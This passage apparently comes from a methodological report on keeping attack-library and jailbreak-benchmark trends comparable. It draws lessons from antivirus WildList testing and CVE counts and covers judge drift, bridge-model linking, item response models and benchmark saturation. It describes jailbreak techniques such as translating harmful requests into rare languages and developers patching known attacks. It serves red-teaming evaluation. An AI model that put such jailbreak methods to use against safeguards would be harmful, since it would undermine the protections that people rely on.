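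Trend Micro had done badly in recent VB100 tests, though Genes denied that this was the reason. Symantec, which had taken part in 38 consecutive tests, defended the award in iTnews' *Symantec pledges support to VB100 tests*. Its product director, Kevin Haley, argued that "the perfect set doesn't exist" and that a tester has to pick some point in time. Each company's opinion suited its results, so neither is very strong evidence. Panda's criticism is harder to dismiss, because Panda submitted more viruses to the WildList than anyone else while refusing to take part in VB100.

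### What the common list was good for

The WildList's defenders did not claim that it covered every threat. In *The wild WildList*, Landesman (2007) admits most of the faults that critics had identified. She argues that a clear, widely accepted standard had improved detection across the industry and helped users tell real antivirus products from fake ones. Fake products were a serious concern in 2007, when criminals sold "scanners" that invented infections or installed malware. These scanners could not earn a VB100 award, even if the list was out of date.

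With a common list of verified samples, testers could also check one another's work. At the Reykjavik workshop, almost everyone agreed that the WildList no longer measured how well a product protected its users, but Abrams still credits it with making testing scientifically repeatable. Some earlier collections had been full of corrupted files and other junk. Gordon also considered tests based on the list far better than zoo tests.

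Tests based on the list were not always repeatable, because it sometimes gave a virus's family without saying which variant was in circulation. Two testers could therefore use different viruses under the same name. Virus Bulletin once reported that the product made by Bontchev's company had missed One_Half, a listed virus, but the reviewers had used a different variant from the one on the list.

Bontchev advised using the WildList only to reject products. He said users should avoid any product that missed viruses companies had known about for months. Products that caught them all were worth considering, and testers should then compare them on a much larger collection. The same advice would suit a library of old, published jailbreaks.

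### Weighting viruses by how common they are

Most tests based on the WildList counted every virus equally. Gordon gives the example of two viruses on the list in 1997, Ping_Pong.B and Wazzu. Missing either one had the same effect on a product's score, although the average computer was far more likely to catch Wazzu. She suggests that a perfect test would weight each virus by the chance that a user encounters it and suffers harm. These weights would differ between users, since a Word virus is no threat to someone who doesn't use Word.

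Gordon thought that data from IBM would make such a test feasible, but not yet practical for certification, because a certifier would need to collect its own data. A proposed British government scheme used a cruder version. It would have required products to detect all the viruses that were causing attacks and at least 90% of an approved collection of the rest. Similarly, Marx and Dessmann suggested that a product might pass if it caught the 1,000 most important threats and missed only a few of the others.

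Deciding what to count is difficult too. In July 2007, Microsoft published separate lists of common threats. Only one of the top ten that its desktop products had blocked could ever have qualified for the WildList, compared with eight of the ten most active email threats. Most of those eight were old worms such as Netsky and Bagle. Infected computers that no one had cleaned were still sending huge numbers of copies, which almost any antivirus product would block. A test that weighted threats by the number of infected emails would therefore give most of the weight to these worms, and scores would again cluster near 100%.

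Counting infections has its own problems. Trend Micro's online scanner found 561,626 files containing one common exploit, but on only 44,182 computers. A tester who counted files instead of computers would give the exploit almost 13 times as much weight. Both counts also leave out malware the scanner cannot detect, which is the malware that most needs testing.

### Fresh samples and new pass marks

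The WildList Organization eventually dropped its requirement that malware copy itself. According to the security company Cyren, it released an Extended WildList in August 2011 that also covered Trojans and similar programs, and Virus Bulletin planned to use it for VB100. Virus Bulletin later changed the test in several steps:

| VB100 rules | Malware used for certification | Share a product could miss |
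|---|---|---|
| Before version 1.1 | WildList | none |
| Version 1.1 | WildList | 0.5% |
| Version 1.4 | 1,000 to 2,000 recent samples | 25% |

According to its *VB100 methodology*, Virus Bulletin relaxed the rule in version 1.1 to better reflect real-world use. That version also added a Diversity Test, which used a wider range of malware and did not affect certification. Version 1.4, described in *VB100 Methodology*, removed that test and introduced grades from A+ (at least 99.5% detected) to D (at least 75%).

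A product that detects 80% of the samples would have failed under the first two sets of rules but passes with a D under the third. The share of products with a VB100 certificate could therefore rise even if no product improved. The new samples may be harder to detect, since companies no longer get months to prepare for a published list. A product's detection rate could therefore fall without the product getting worse. Neither the certificates nor the detection rates form a continuous series across these changes.

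According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs*, the samples now come mainly from threats the company itself has recently encountered. This is much faster than waiting for two volunteers, but it makes the test depend on what one company sees. The FAQs also warn readers not to compare products by their VB100 results, partly because the company may test them at different times.

Vendors and testers set up the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008, during the dispute over the WildList. AMTSO maintains a shared repository of samples, the Real Time Threat List. AV-Comparatives' *Certification Tests* names this list as the source for the lab's certifications. AMTSO also has a standard for testers' conduct. In its plan for the 2026 VB100 tests, Virus Bulletin (2025) promises to follow the standard by announcing tests publicly, treating all products equally, and disclosing its funding,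 any conflicts of interest and any known imbalance in the test's design. These rules make selection easier to see but can't ensure that the samples represent the threats users face.

Vendors get at least a week to dispute their results before publication. Virus Bulletin sends them a list of the samples their product missed, and it may remove samples that turn out to be corrupted or not malicious. Suppose a product misses 8 of 1,000 samples, for a score of 99.2% and an A. If the vendor shows that four of the eight were corrupted, the score becomes 992 out of 996, or 99.6%, and the grade rises to A+.

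The vendor has no reason to look for corrupted files among the samples its product detected. The resulting bias makes little difference when scores are high. If 20 of the detected samples were also corrupted, removing them would lower the score only from 99.60% to 99.59%. The greater risk is that the tester accepts weak objections to valid samples, since removing four misses is enough to change the grade. Virus Bulletin reduces this risk by checking the samples itself before it sends out results, and it makes the final decision on every dispute.

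### CVE: more searching, more entries

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known software flaw its own identifier. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the catalogue with government funding. A flaw can be listed even if no attacker has ever used it. The catalogue gained about 18,000 entries in 2020 and about 48,000 in 2025.

The count depends on how many flaws people find and report as well as on how many exist, so its rise over those five years doesn't show that software became much less secure. Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws and researchers find 5% of them in a year, which adds 50 entries. Some years later, the program has only 800 undiscovered flaws, but twice as many researchers are looking and they find 10%. The catalogue gains 80 entries that year, 60% more than before, even though the program had 20% fewer flaws to find.

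The number of CVE entries also depends on the rules for adding them. MITRE lets hundreds of other organisations, including software companies, assign identifiers for the products they cover. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, joined them in February 2024. Almost any kernel bug might turn out to be a security problem, so they cautiously assign an identifier to nearly every bug fix that could affect security. They now add thousands of entries a year, many for bugs that would previously have had none.

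*Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) describes four kinds of bias in vulnerability counts. Christey and Martin each helped to run a vulnerability database, and wrote that they were "sick of" sloppy research based on such databases. Selection bias, as they use the term, comes from researchers' choices of which software to examine and how, and from the limited number of sources that a database can monitor. Publication bias arises because researchers publish only some of their findings, and databases accept only some of those.

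They coined the name "abstraction bias" for differences in how databases divide flaws into entries. One database might give ten related flaws a single identifier where another gives each its own, so a researcher who switches between the two could report a tenfold change even though the software hasn't changed. Measurement bias covers mistakes in checking and rating flaws. When a report is vague, for example, databases often assume the worst possible impact, so poorly described flaws look more severe than they are.

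A few people can noticeably change the totals. In August 2008, a single researcher with a simple search method caused a spike in the count of flaws involving symbolic links (files that point to other files). From 2012, two researchers who concentrated on one product greatly increased its count. The count for industrial control systems fell when a prominent researcher stopped publishing the flaws he found and kept them as a competitive advantage for his new business. Anyone looking only at the totals could have thought these systems had become safer.

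AI agents that search code for flaws can have the same effect as that researcher in 2008, on a much larger scale. The flaws they find were already in the software, so the catalogue can grow fastest when developers are fixing the most problems. To tell whether growth came from more searching or more flaws, an analyst would need to know how much searching people and programs had done each year, which CVE does not record.

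### Which entries get a severity score

Many analysts try to avoid the problem of raw counts by looking only at severe flaws. They often identify these with the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. NIST fell far behind on this work in early 2024. In April 2026, it stopped trying to analyse every new entry and began prioritising flaws that attackers are known to use, flaws in software used by the federal government, and flaws in other critical software.

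This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it changes the meaning of any statistic based on NIST's analysis. Flaws that attackers exploit are probably more severe than average. If NIST analyses mostly those, the average severity score can rise even if the average severity of all flaws stays the same. An analyst who leaves out unscored entries would mistake the effect of the new policy for a worsening threat.

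### Known Exploited Vulnerabilities

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a much smaller catalogue, Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), since November 2021. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have used it or tried to, and a clear action that users can take, such as installing an update. A researcher's demonstration that an attack is possible is not enough. By the end of 2025, KEV had about 1,500 entries, compared with more than 300,000 in CVE.

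This rule excludes most of the flaws that only researchers care about, as the WildList excluded zoo viruses. An increase in people searching for flaws therefore affects KEV much less than CVE. But KEV misses flaws that attackers exploit without anyone noticing, and those that have no identifier or no clear remedy. It also gives each flaw a single entry, whether it was used against one company or thousands.

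The number of new KEV entries can rise because attackers exploit more flaws or because defenders get better at noticing and reporting exploitation, so it doesn't measure attacks directly either. Cascade seemed extinct while antivirus products quietly removed it, and a skilled attacker who leaves no trace can similarly keep a flaw out of KEV.

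## Methods for keeping a trend comparable when the library changes

Curators have to update an attack library to keep it from measuring only old attacks, but each update changes what the library measures. The methods below let them update it and still compare new models with old ones. The simplest methods take almost no effort, but they have to start before the first change because evaluators cannot later recover responses they didn't save.

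### Records and frozen editions

The curator writes down in advance what an attack must do to enter the library and what would make her remove it. For example, she might retire an attack only after it has failed on every model in two consecutive editions. This stops her from dropping an attack after seeing which models' scores it lowers. The rule doesn't make the library representative, and retiring attacks that no longer work still makes models look worse, but readers can allow for this effect if she follows the same rule in every edition.

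Each edition of the library gets a number and then never changes. A dated log lists every addition and removal, with the reason and the attack's latest success rate on each model. Readers need those rates to work out which way a removal moved the trend.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results for every test item. One objection is that developers patch published attacks. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) favour protecting test items but publishing procedures, because they argue that releasing the items degrades a benchmark while releasing the procedures makes it more reliable. A curator can also keep the text of each attack secret and publish only a code number for it with its result on every model, so that readers can still recompute the trend.

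The log should also include the conditions of each test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, records attack results with the target model, judge, attacker's access and number of attempts. It avoids comparing figures across papers when these conditions differed enough to change what was measured. It recommends setting the number of attempts in advance and repeatedly testing the same locked model versions.

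### Changing the judge

A new judge can change the ASR even when the attacks and the models stay the same. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, ran 25 of garak's attack categories on three models and had two judges label the same set of about 23,000 responses. One judge was garak's own detectors, most of which look for particular words or patterns. The other was a language model, Grok 4.1. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and in six of those they disagreed on more than half.

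The team used GPT-5.2 as a reference to find out which judge was more accurate. Across the 22 categories, Grok's labels matched the reference 89% of the time and those of garak's detectors matched 72%. But the detectors did better in four categories, so switching every category to Grok would have made some results less accurate. The reference is also imperfect, as it matched a human's labels on 93% of 200 responses. Erez and colleagues estimate that a category's ASR can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the judge. This is an upper bound because it assumes that all of a judge's errors push the ASR the same way.

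The choice of judge can also determine which attacks stay in the library. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* includes an attack that translates requests into less common languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by a check for refusal phrases and 2.7% when judged by a language model, which ranked it first and last, respectively, among eight attacks. Of 50 responses from one model that the researchers read, 31 only translated the request back into English. A curator who retires attacks with success rates below 5% would keep this attack if using the refusal check and drop it if using the language model.

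Evaluators can keep a trend comparable when the judge changes by saving every response and rescoring the old ones with the new judge. Rescoring works even for models that developers have since withdrawn. It doesn't work well for adaptive attacks guided by the judge, because a different judge would have led the attacker to try different prompts.

A judge that runs on a company's servers can change without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a check for this, in which the evaluator sets aside some human-labeled responses and has the judge rescore them at regular intervals. The responses and labels never change, so any lasting shift in the scores comes from the judge.

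People's standards drift as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes on Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For unchanged pairs of models, the share of outright rejections rose at a rate of about 21 percentage points a year, from a base of 17.1%. If human judges of jailbreaks became stricter about what counts as harmful, the ASR would also rise. Mixing old responses in with the new ones would reveal this drift.

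Even a judge that never changes can be biased against one model. In FAR.AI's check of its own judge, Timm and colleagues found that it wrongly counted 4.6% of failed attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro as successes, but none of those on Claude Opus 4.7. The gap comes from only four mistakes, so it may be partly chance, but it is a good reason to check the judge by hand on every new model.

### Linking two editions through a bridge model

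Suppose an evaluator tests models A and B on one edition of a library, then tests B and C on the edition that replaces it.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition 1 | 40% | 20% | not run |
| Edition 2 | not run | 50% | 30% |

The bridge model, B, did not change, but its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 20% on edition 1 to 50% on edition 2, so edition 2 has much stronger attacks. The raw scores for A on edition 1 (40%) and C on edition 2 (30%) are therefore not directly comparable, and joining them would give a misleading fall in ASR. We can use B's two scores to estimate what C would have scored on edition 1.

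The usual way to link the editions is to compare odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. B's odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 on edition 1 and 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 on edition 2, so the new edition multiplies the odds by four. C's odds on edition 2 are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Dividing by four gives estimated odds of 0.107 on edition 1, which is a probability of 0.107 / 1.107, or about 9.7%. The linked trend is a fall from 40% to about 9.7%.

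Other ways of linking give different answers:

| Method | Calculation | C on edition 1's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | 20% − (50% − 30%) | 0% |
| Ratios | 20% × 30 / 50 | 12% |
| Odds | 0.25 × 0.43 / 1, converted to a probability | 9.7% |

Unlike ratios, odds never produce an impossible percentage, and they give the same result whether the evaluator counts successful attacks or resisted ones. B resisted 80% of attacks on edition 1 and 50% on edition 2, and C resisted 70% on edition 2, so the ratio method would estimate that C resists 80% × 70 / 50, or 112%, of the attacks on edition 1.

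The choice between the ratio and odds methods matters less when success rates are low. When GPT-5.6 Sol is used to link Gray Swan's two editions, the ratio method gives a success rate of 2.7% against Claude Opus 5 on the newer edition, and the odds method gives 2.9%.

All of these methods assume that the new edition affects C the same way it affects B, on whichever scale the evaluator chose. Testing that assumption requires more than one bridge model. The evaluator can then plot the bridge models' new scores against their old ones and check whether the slope is 1, as it should be if the new edition shifts every model by the same amount.

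*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares AI systems' scores on the old and new versions of two capability tests. If the line relating new scores to old ones has a slope of 1, a simple shift converts one to the other. The first test, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimates the length of task a system can complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. For the seven systems with results on both versions, the slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. For six systems that took both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in log odds but 1.31 in raw percentages, so an evaluator could conclude that a simple shift fits or doesn't fit, depending on the scale.

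Both comparisons included so few systems that, by Costa's calculation, they could reliably detect only slopes that differed from 1 by about 25% or more. In the example, a slope of 1.25 in log odds would put C at 11.3% instead of 9.7%, and a slope of 0.75 would put it at 7.5%. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems if the results were equally noisy and similarly spread out. Few evaluators will run that many old models on every new edition, but a smaller panel that covers a wide range of scores could still be more precise than these two comparisons.

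Chance adds more uncertainty. If each edition has 200 attacks and the results are independent, the 95% interval for C's linked score is about 5.9% to 15.5%, even if the slope is exactly 1.

The best bridge model is one against which attacks succeed fairly often but not always. If B had lost to only two of 200 attacks on edition 1, one more successful attack would have raised its odds, and therefore C's linked odds, by about half. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests that compare every model with one fixed model. OpenAI's o3 beat all the others on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those comparisons did not help rank the other models.

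An evaluator can also link editions by keeping some of the same attacks in both. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a careful way to do this for banks of test questions. The method drops shared questions with unreliable estimates, then repeats the link for many plausible values of the rest so that the uncertainty carries over into the final scores. The link still works if individual questions become easier or harder, as long as the shared set as a whole does not. Attack libraries often fail to meet even this condition, because developers patch known attacks, which weakens the whole shared set. It is therefore usually safer to link editions by running old models on new attacks than by running new models on old attacks.

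### Chains of editions and missing models

Linking does not remove the bias from selecting attacks on an old model's failures. Suppose every model in a series is equally resistant, but each edition consists of attacks that beat the older of the two models tested on it. On fresh attempts, the attacks succeed 50% of the time against the older model and 40% against the newer one, because they fit the older model's weaknesses. Each comparison multiplies the odds of a successful attack by (0.4 / 0.6) / (0.5 / 0.5), or two thirds.

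| Model | ASR linked to edition 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 30.8% |
| 4 | 22.9% |
| 5 | 16.5% |
| 6 | 11.6% |

After five editions, the linked ASR has fallen by more than three quarters even though the models have not improved. Random errors partly cancel over a long chain, but these errors all lower the linked ASR. The evaluator can avoid them by using models outside the series to choose each edition's attacks, or detect them by running the first model on the latest edition. In this example, model 1 and model 6 would get about the same score on that edition, provided that neither has a special connection to its attacks.

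That check requires the first model to still be available. If a developer withdraws B before the evaluator finishes edition 2, B can't link the editions. Costa recommends repeatedly testing a panel of models with public weights, since anyone can store an exact copy. In his records of public test results, all 26 systems with METR measurements were closed models, which their developers can withdraw.

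Models with public weights are often easier to attack. If every model in the panel scores near 100% on a library designed for the best-defended systems, the links will be very imprecise, so the panel should include some models with extra safety training.

An evaluator who has to use a closed model should check that it hasn't changed. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) do this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by storing a model's responses to selected prompts and comparing them with later ones. Responses can differ even when the model is the same, so they first measure how often this happens and then look for more differences than that. With this check, an evaluator can avoid using a changed model as a bridge between library versions, but she can't recover the old model.

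### Item response models

Linking by odds is exact only in simple cases, such as when all the attacks in an edition are equally strong. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate each attack's strength and each model's resistance together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model,

P(attack succeeds) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − r)),

where s is the attack's strength and r is the model's resistance. An attack succeeds half the time when the two are equal, and 73% of the time when its strength is one point higher. A program finds the values of s and r that best fit the results. With the strengths fixed, an evaluator can then estimate a new model's resistance from whichever attacks it faced, so the library can change without changing the scale.

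Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, built such a scale for refusing harmful requests. Nine reference models responded to every prompt 40 times. The team kept a prompt only if at least one of the nine responded safely between 20% and 80% of the time, because a prompt that always works or never works gives little information about its strength.

The scale works poorly for a model much more or less resistant than all nine models. In that case, Wang and colleagues search for new prompts that the model refuses about half the time, then run them on the nine to place them on the scale. But if the new model is far more resistant, prompts that succeed against it half the time should almost always succeed against the other nine, which makes their strength hard to estimate. The prompts may also be specific to the new model's weaknesses, since the search used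 that model.

A single resistance score may be too simple. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied item response models to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation among models and fit the data badly, while three explained 77%. HarmBench and AdvBench fell under different factors, although both are collections of harmful requests. AdvBench was grouped with a health benchmark, and only these two were scored by text matching, so the grouping may partly reflect the scoring method. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

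These statistical models need many test-takers, and AI evaluations have far fewer than school exams do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 AdvBench requests that best separated safer models from less safe ones. On the other half, those requests kept only 28% of their apparent ability to separate models, another case of regression to the mean. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme estimates raised the figure to 68%.

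Patching creates a more serious problem because the Rasch model assumes that each attack has a fixed strength and that models differ only in general resistance. Suppose all the attacks in a library succeed half the time on an old model. The developer patches some of them, and the new model blocks those completely but is no better against the rest. If 80 of the library's 100 attacks are patched, the new ASR is 10% and the estimated resistance rises by 2.2 points. If only 20 are patched, the ASR is 40% and the estimate rises by 0.4. The new model's score therefore still depends on how many patched attacks the library holds, which is the dependence the method is supposed to remove.

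A patch can also block a whole family of attacks. The models assume that attack results are independent of one another once strength and resistance are known. If 63 attacks share a template, as some in Gray Swan's first contest did, a developer may block them all with one change. The program would count this as 63 separate pieces of evidence and report too narrow a margin of error. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) acknowledges that real data may violate both assumptions. Item response models can tolerate moderate violations, but patching can easily cause larger ones.

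An evaluator can look for signs of patching in the individual results. A patched model may resist strong, famous attacks but still fail against weaker, obscure ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a statistic that flags such unlikely patterns to detect models they had instructed to be extra cautious on only some prompts. It caught at least 80% of these cases when set to flag 10% of ordinary models. The statistic might also detect patching, which the evaluator could confirm with attacks the developer has not seen.

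### Estimating what a library has missed

Capture–recapture estimates how many flaws nobody has found yet. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for software in which one team looks for flaws but leaves them unfixed, and another team then searches the same program.

Suppose the teams find 40 and 30 flaws, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, there must be 30 / 0.3, or 100. In general,

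estimated total = (first team's count × second team's count) / number found by both.

Together the teams know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. The estimated total would have been 150 with 8 shared flaws and 75 with 16.

The method assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more likely than any other flaw to be found by the second team. This assumption fails when some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 200 flaws, 20 easy and 180 hard. The first team finds 80% of the easy ones and 13.3% of the hard ones, for a total of 16 + 24 = 40. The second finds 60% and 10%, for a total of 12 + 18 = 30. On average, the teams have 9.6 easy flaws and 2.4 hard ones in common, or 12 altogether. The formula again gives 100, which is half the true number.

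Teams that look for jailbreaks often find many of the same flaws, because they read the same papers and start with the same well-known tricks. The formula then gives too low a total. It can also give too high a total when teams have very different specialities and find few of the same flaws.

The number of flaws also has to stay the same, so the developer can't patch or update the model between the two searches. And the teams have to agree on what counts as one flaw, to avoid the abstraction bias found in vulnerability databases. For example, FAR.AI's 100 million combinations might exploit only a few dozen weaknesses.

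If these conditions roughly hold, the result helps show how much of the target population a library covers. In the first example, the 58 known flaws are about 58% of the estimated total, so the coverage, P(S), in the bias formula is about 0.58. An evaluator still needs some of the missing attacks to find out whether they work better or worse than the known ones.

### Testing for saturation

Developers often call a test saturated without saying how they decided. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, treat it as a statistical question about whether the best models' scores differ by more than the uncertainty in them. Their index uses the highest score, s₁, the fifth-highest, s₅, and the number of test items, n:

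SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²).

The index is 1 when the top five models have the same score and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Suppose a library has 400 attacks, the best model resists 99% of them, and the fifth-best resists 95%. Then SE is about 0.054, R is 0.75 and the index is 0.57, which Akhtar and colleagues would call moderate saturation.

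The standard formula for independent items divides by n instead of √n. The team used √n so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate its results. With n, the index in this example would be almost zero, and the library would not look saturated. When the team switched to n for its real benchmarks, their order stayed similar, but only 18.3% remained in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing tests than for deciding when to retire one.

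Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the team counts as high saturation, and 14 of these had an index of at least 0.9. Older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The relationship with size is partly due to the formula, because the same gap between models gives a lower index on a larger test.

Keeping test items private did not seem to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Private items may also help show whether saturation reflects real improvement in the models, since developers may have only patched the specific attacks in a public library.

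The index also doesn't show whether the leading models resist attacks well. If attacks succeeded against each of the five 95% of the time, their scores could be just as close together. Akhtar and colleagues call a test stagnant, rather than saturated, when the leaders have similar scores but are not near the limit of what the test can measure.

A test can also become too easy on average and still separate models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes questions about Taiwan chosen to suit the models available in late August 2026. By mid-October, only 29 of 108 models scored in the intended range of 46.9% to 74.6%. But scores ranged from 0% to 91.6%, so the questions remained useful for comparing models.

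A retired library can be worth sampling occasionally, in case a developer has accidentally undone an old fix. If 60 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of retired attacks that would succeed is about 5%, by the same calculation as for FAR.AI's 1,000 draws.

### Jailbreak Distillation

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to replace old attacks automatically. The researchers start with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and run existing attack programs on four small models with public weights, called development models. This produces a large pool of attack prompts, from which a selection rule picks 500. The evaluator runs the same 500 on every model she wants to compare, and can renew the benchmark by repeating the process with new attacks or new development models.

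The team compared several selection rules on ten models that had played no part in building the benchmark:

| Selection rule | Average ASR | Requests covered | Pairs of models separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 95% | 39 of 45 |
| Prompts that beat the most development models | 81.8% | 77.5% | 32 of 45 |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 100% | 38 of 45 |

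Choosing the most successful prompts raised the average attack success rate (ASR) by almost 29 points but made the benchmark worse at separating models, because many of the prompts worked on nearly all of them. Two models count as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of their ASRs do not overlap. For measuring a trend, it would be better to choose prompts at random or take the best ones for each request, as long as the curator uses the same rule in every edition.

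The attacks transferred well. In a wider test with 13 other models, ten had a higher attack success rate than the average for the four development models. One reason may be that Llama 2, one of those four, is unusually cautious and lowers the average.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark was biased against models related to those used to develop it. They rebuilt it without the Llama development models and retested two other Llama models, then did the same for Gemma. All four ASRs fell, but only by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and the team found no evidence of significant bias. However, three of the four models had ASRs above 90%, which left little room for bias to raise them further. The fourth, a version of Llama 3 with extra protection against jailbreaks, fell from 7.0% to 5.6%, a drop of one fifth.

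Rebuilding the benchmark without any of its original prompts gave a similar ranking of the ten models, with only four of the 45 pairs in a different order. That is encouraging for an evaluator who wants to know which models are safer, but it doesn't show that scores are comparable between editions. To compare scores, she still needs a bridge model, preferably one that isn't a development model.

Any of the non-random rules will leave some selection bias. Like Gray Swan's requirement that attacks transfer, these rules tend to miss weaknesses that only one new model has. Replacing the development models with newer ones in each edition would help, but the new edition would then favour attacks that fit those models. The attack programs also come from published research, so the benchmark inherits the publication filter.

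### Reporting checklist

The checklist also includes three practices from earlier cases: keeping attackers out of training, drawing attacks at random, and weighting them by how common they are.

| Practice | Bias it addresses |
|---|---|
| Publish the rules for adding and retiring attacks before testing | Changing the library after seeing who benefits |
| Freeze each edition and log changes, with reasons and success rates | Mistaking new contents for new behaviour |
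| Fix the number of attempts and report it | A higher ASR from more tries |
| Save responses and rescore them when the judge changes | Mistaking a new judge for new behaviour |
| Check the judge by hand on each new model | Different judging errors for different models |
| Rerun any model whose failures supplied attacks | Successes that got in by luck |
| Choose attacks on models outside the comparison | Attacks that fit one model's weaknesses |
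| Run several stored models on both editions | Changes in the strength of the attacks |
| Include attackers that developers have not trained against | Patching of known attacks |
| Draw attacks at random from a stated list | Hand-picking |
| Weight attacks by how often users meet them | Giving rare and common attacks equal influence |
| Have two teams search separately and report their overlap | Overestimating how much the library covers |
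| Report the uncertainty in the leaders' scores before retiring a test | Dropping a test that still separates models |
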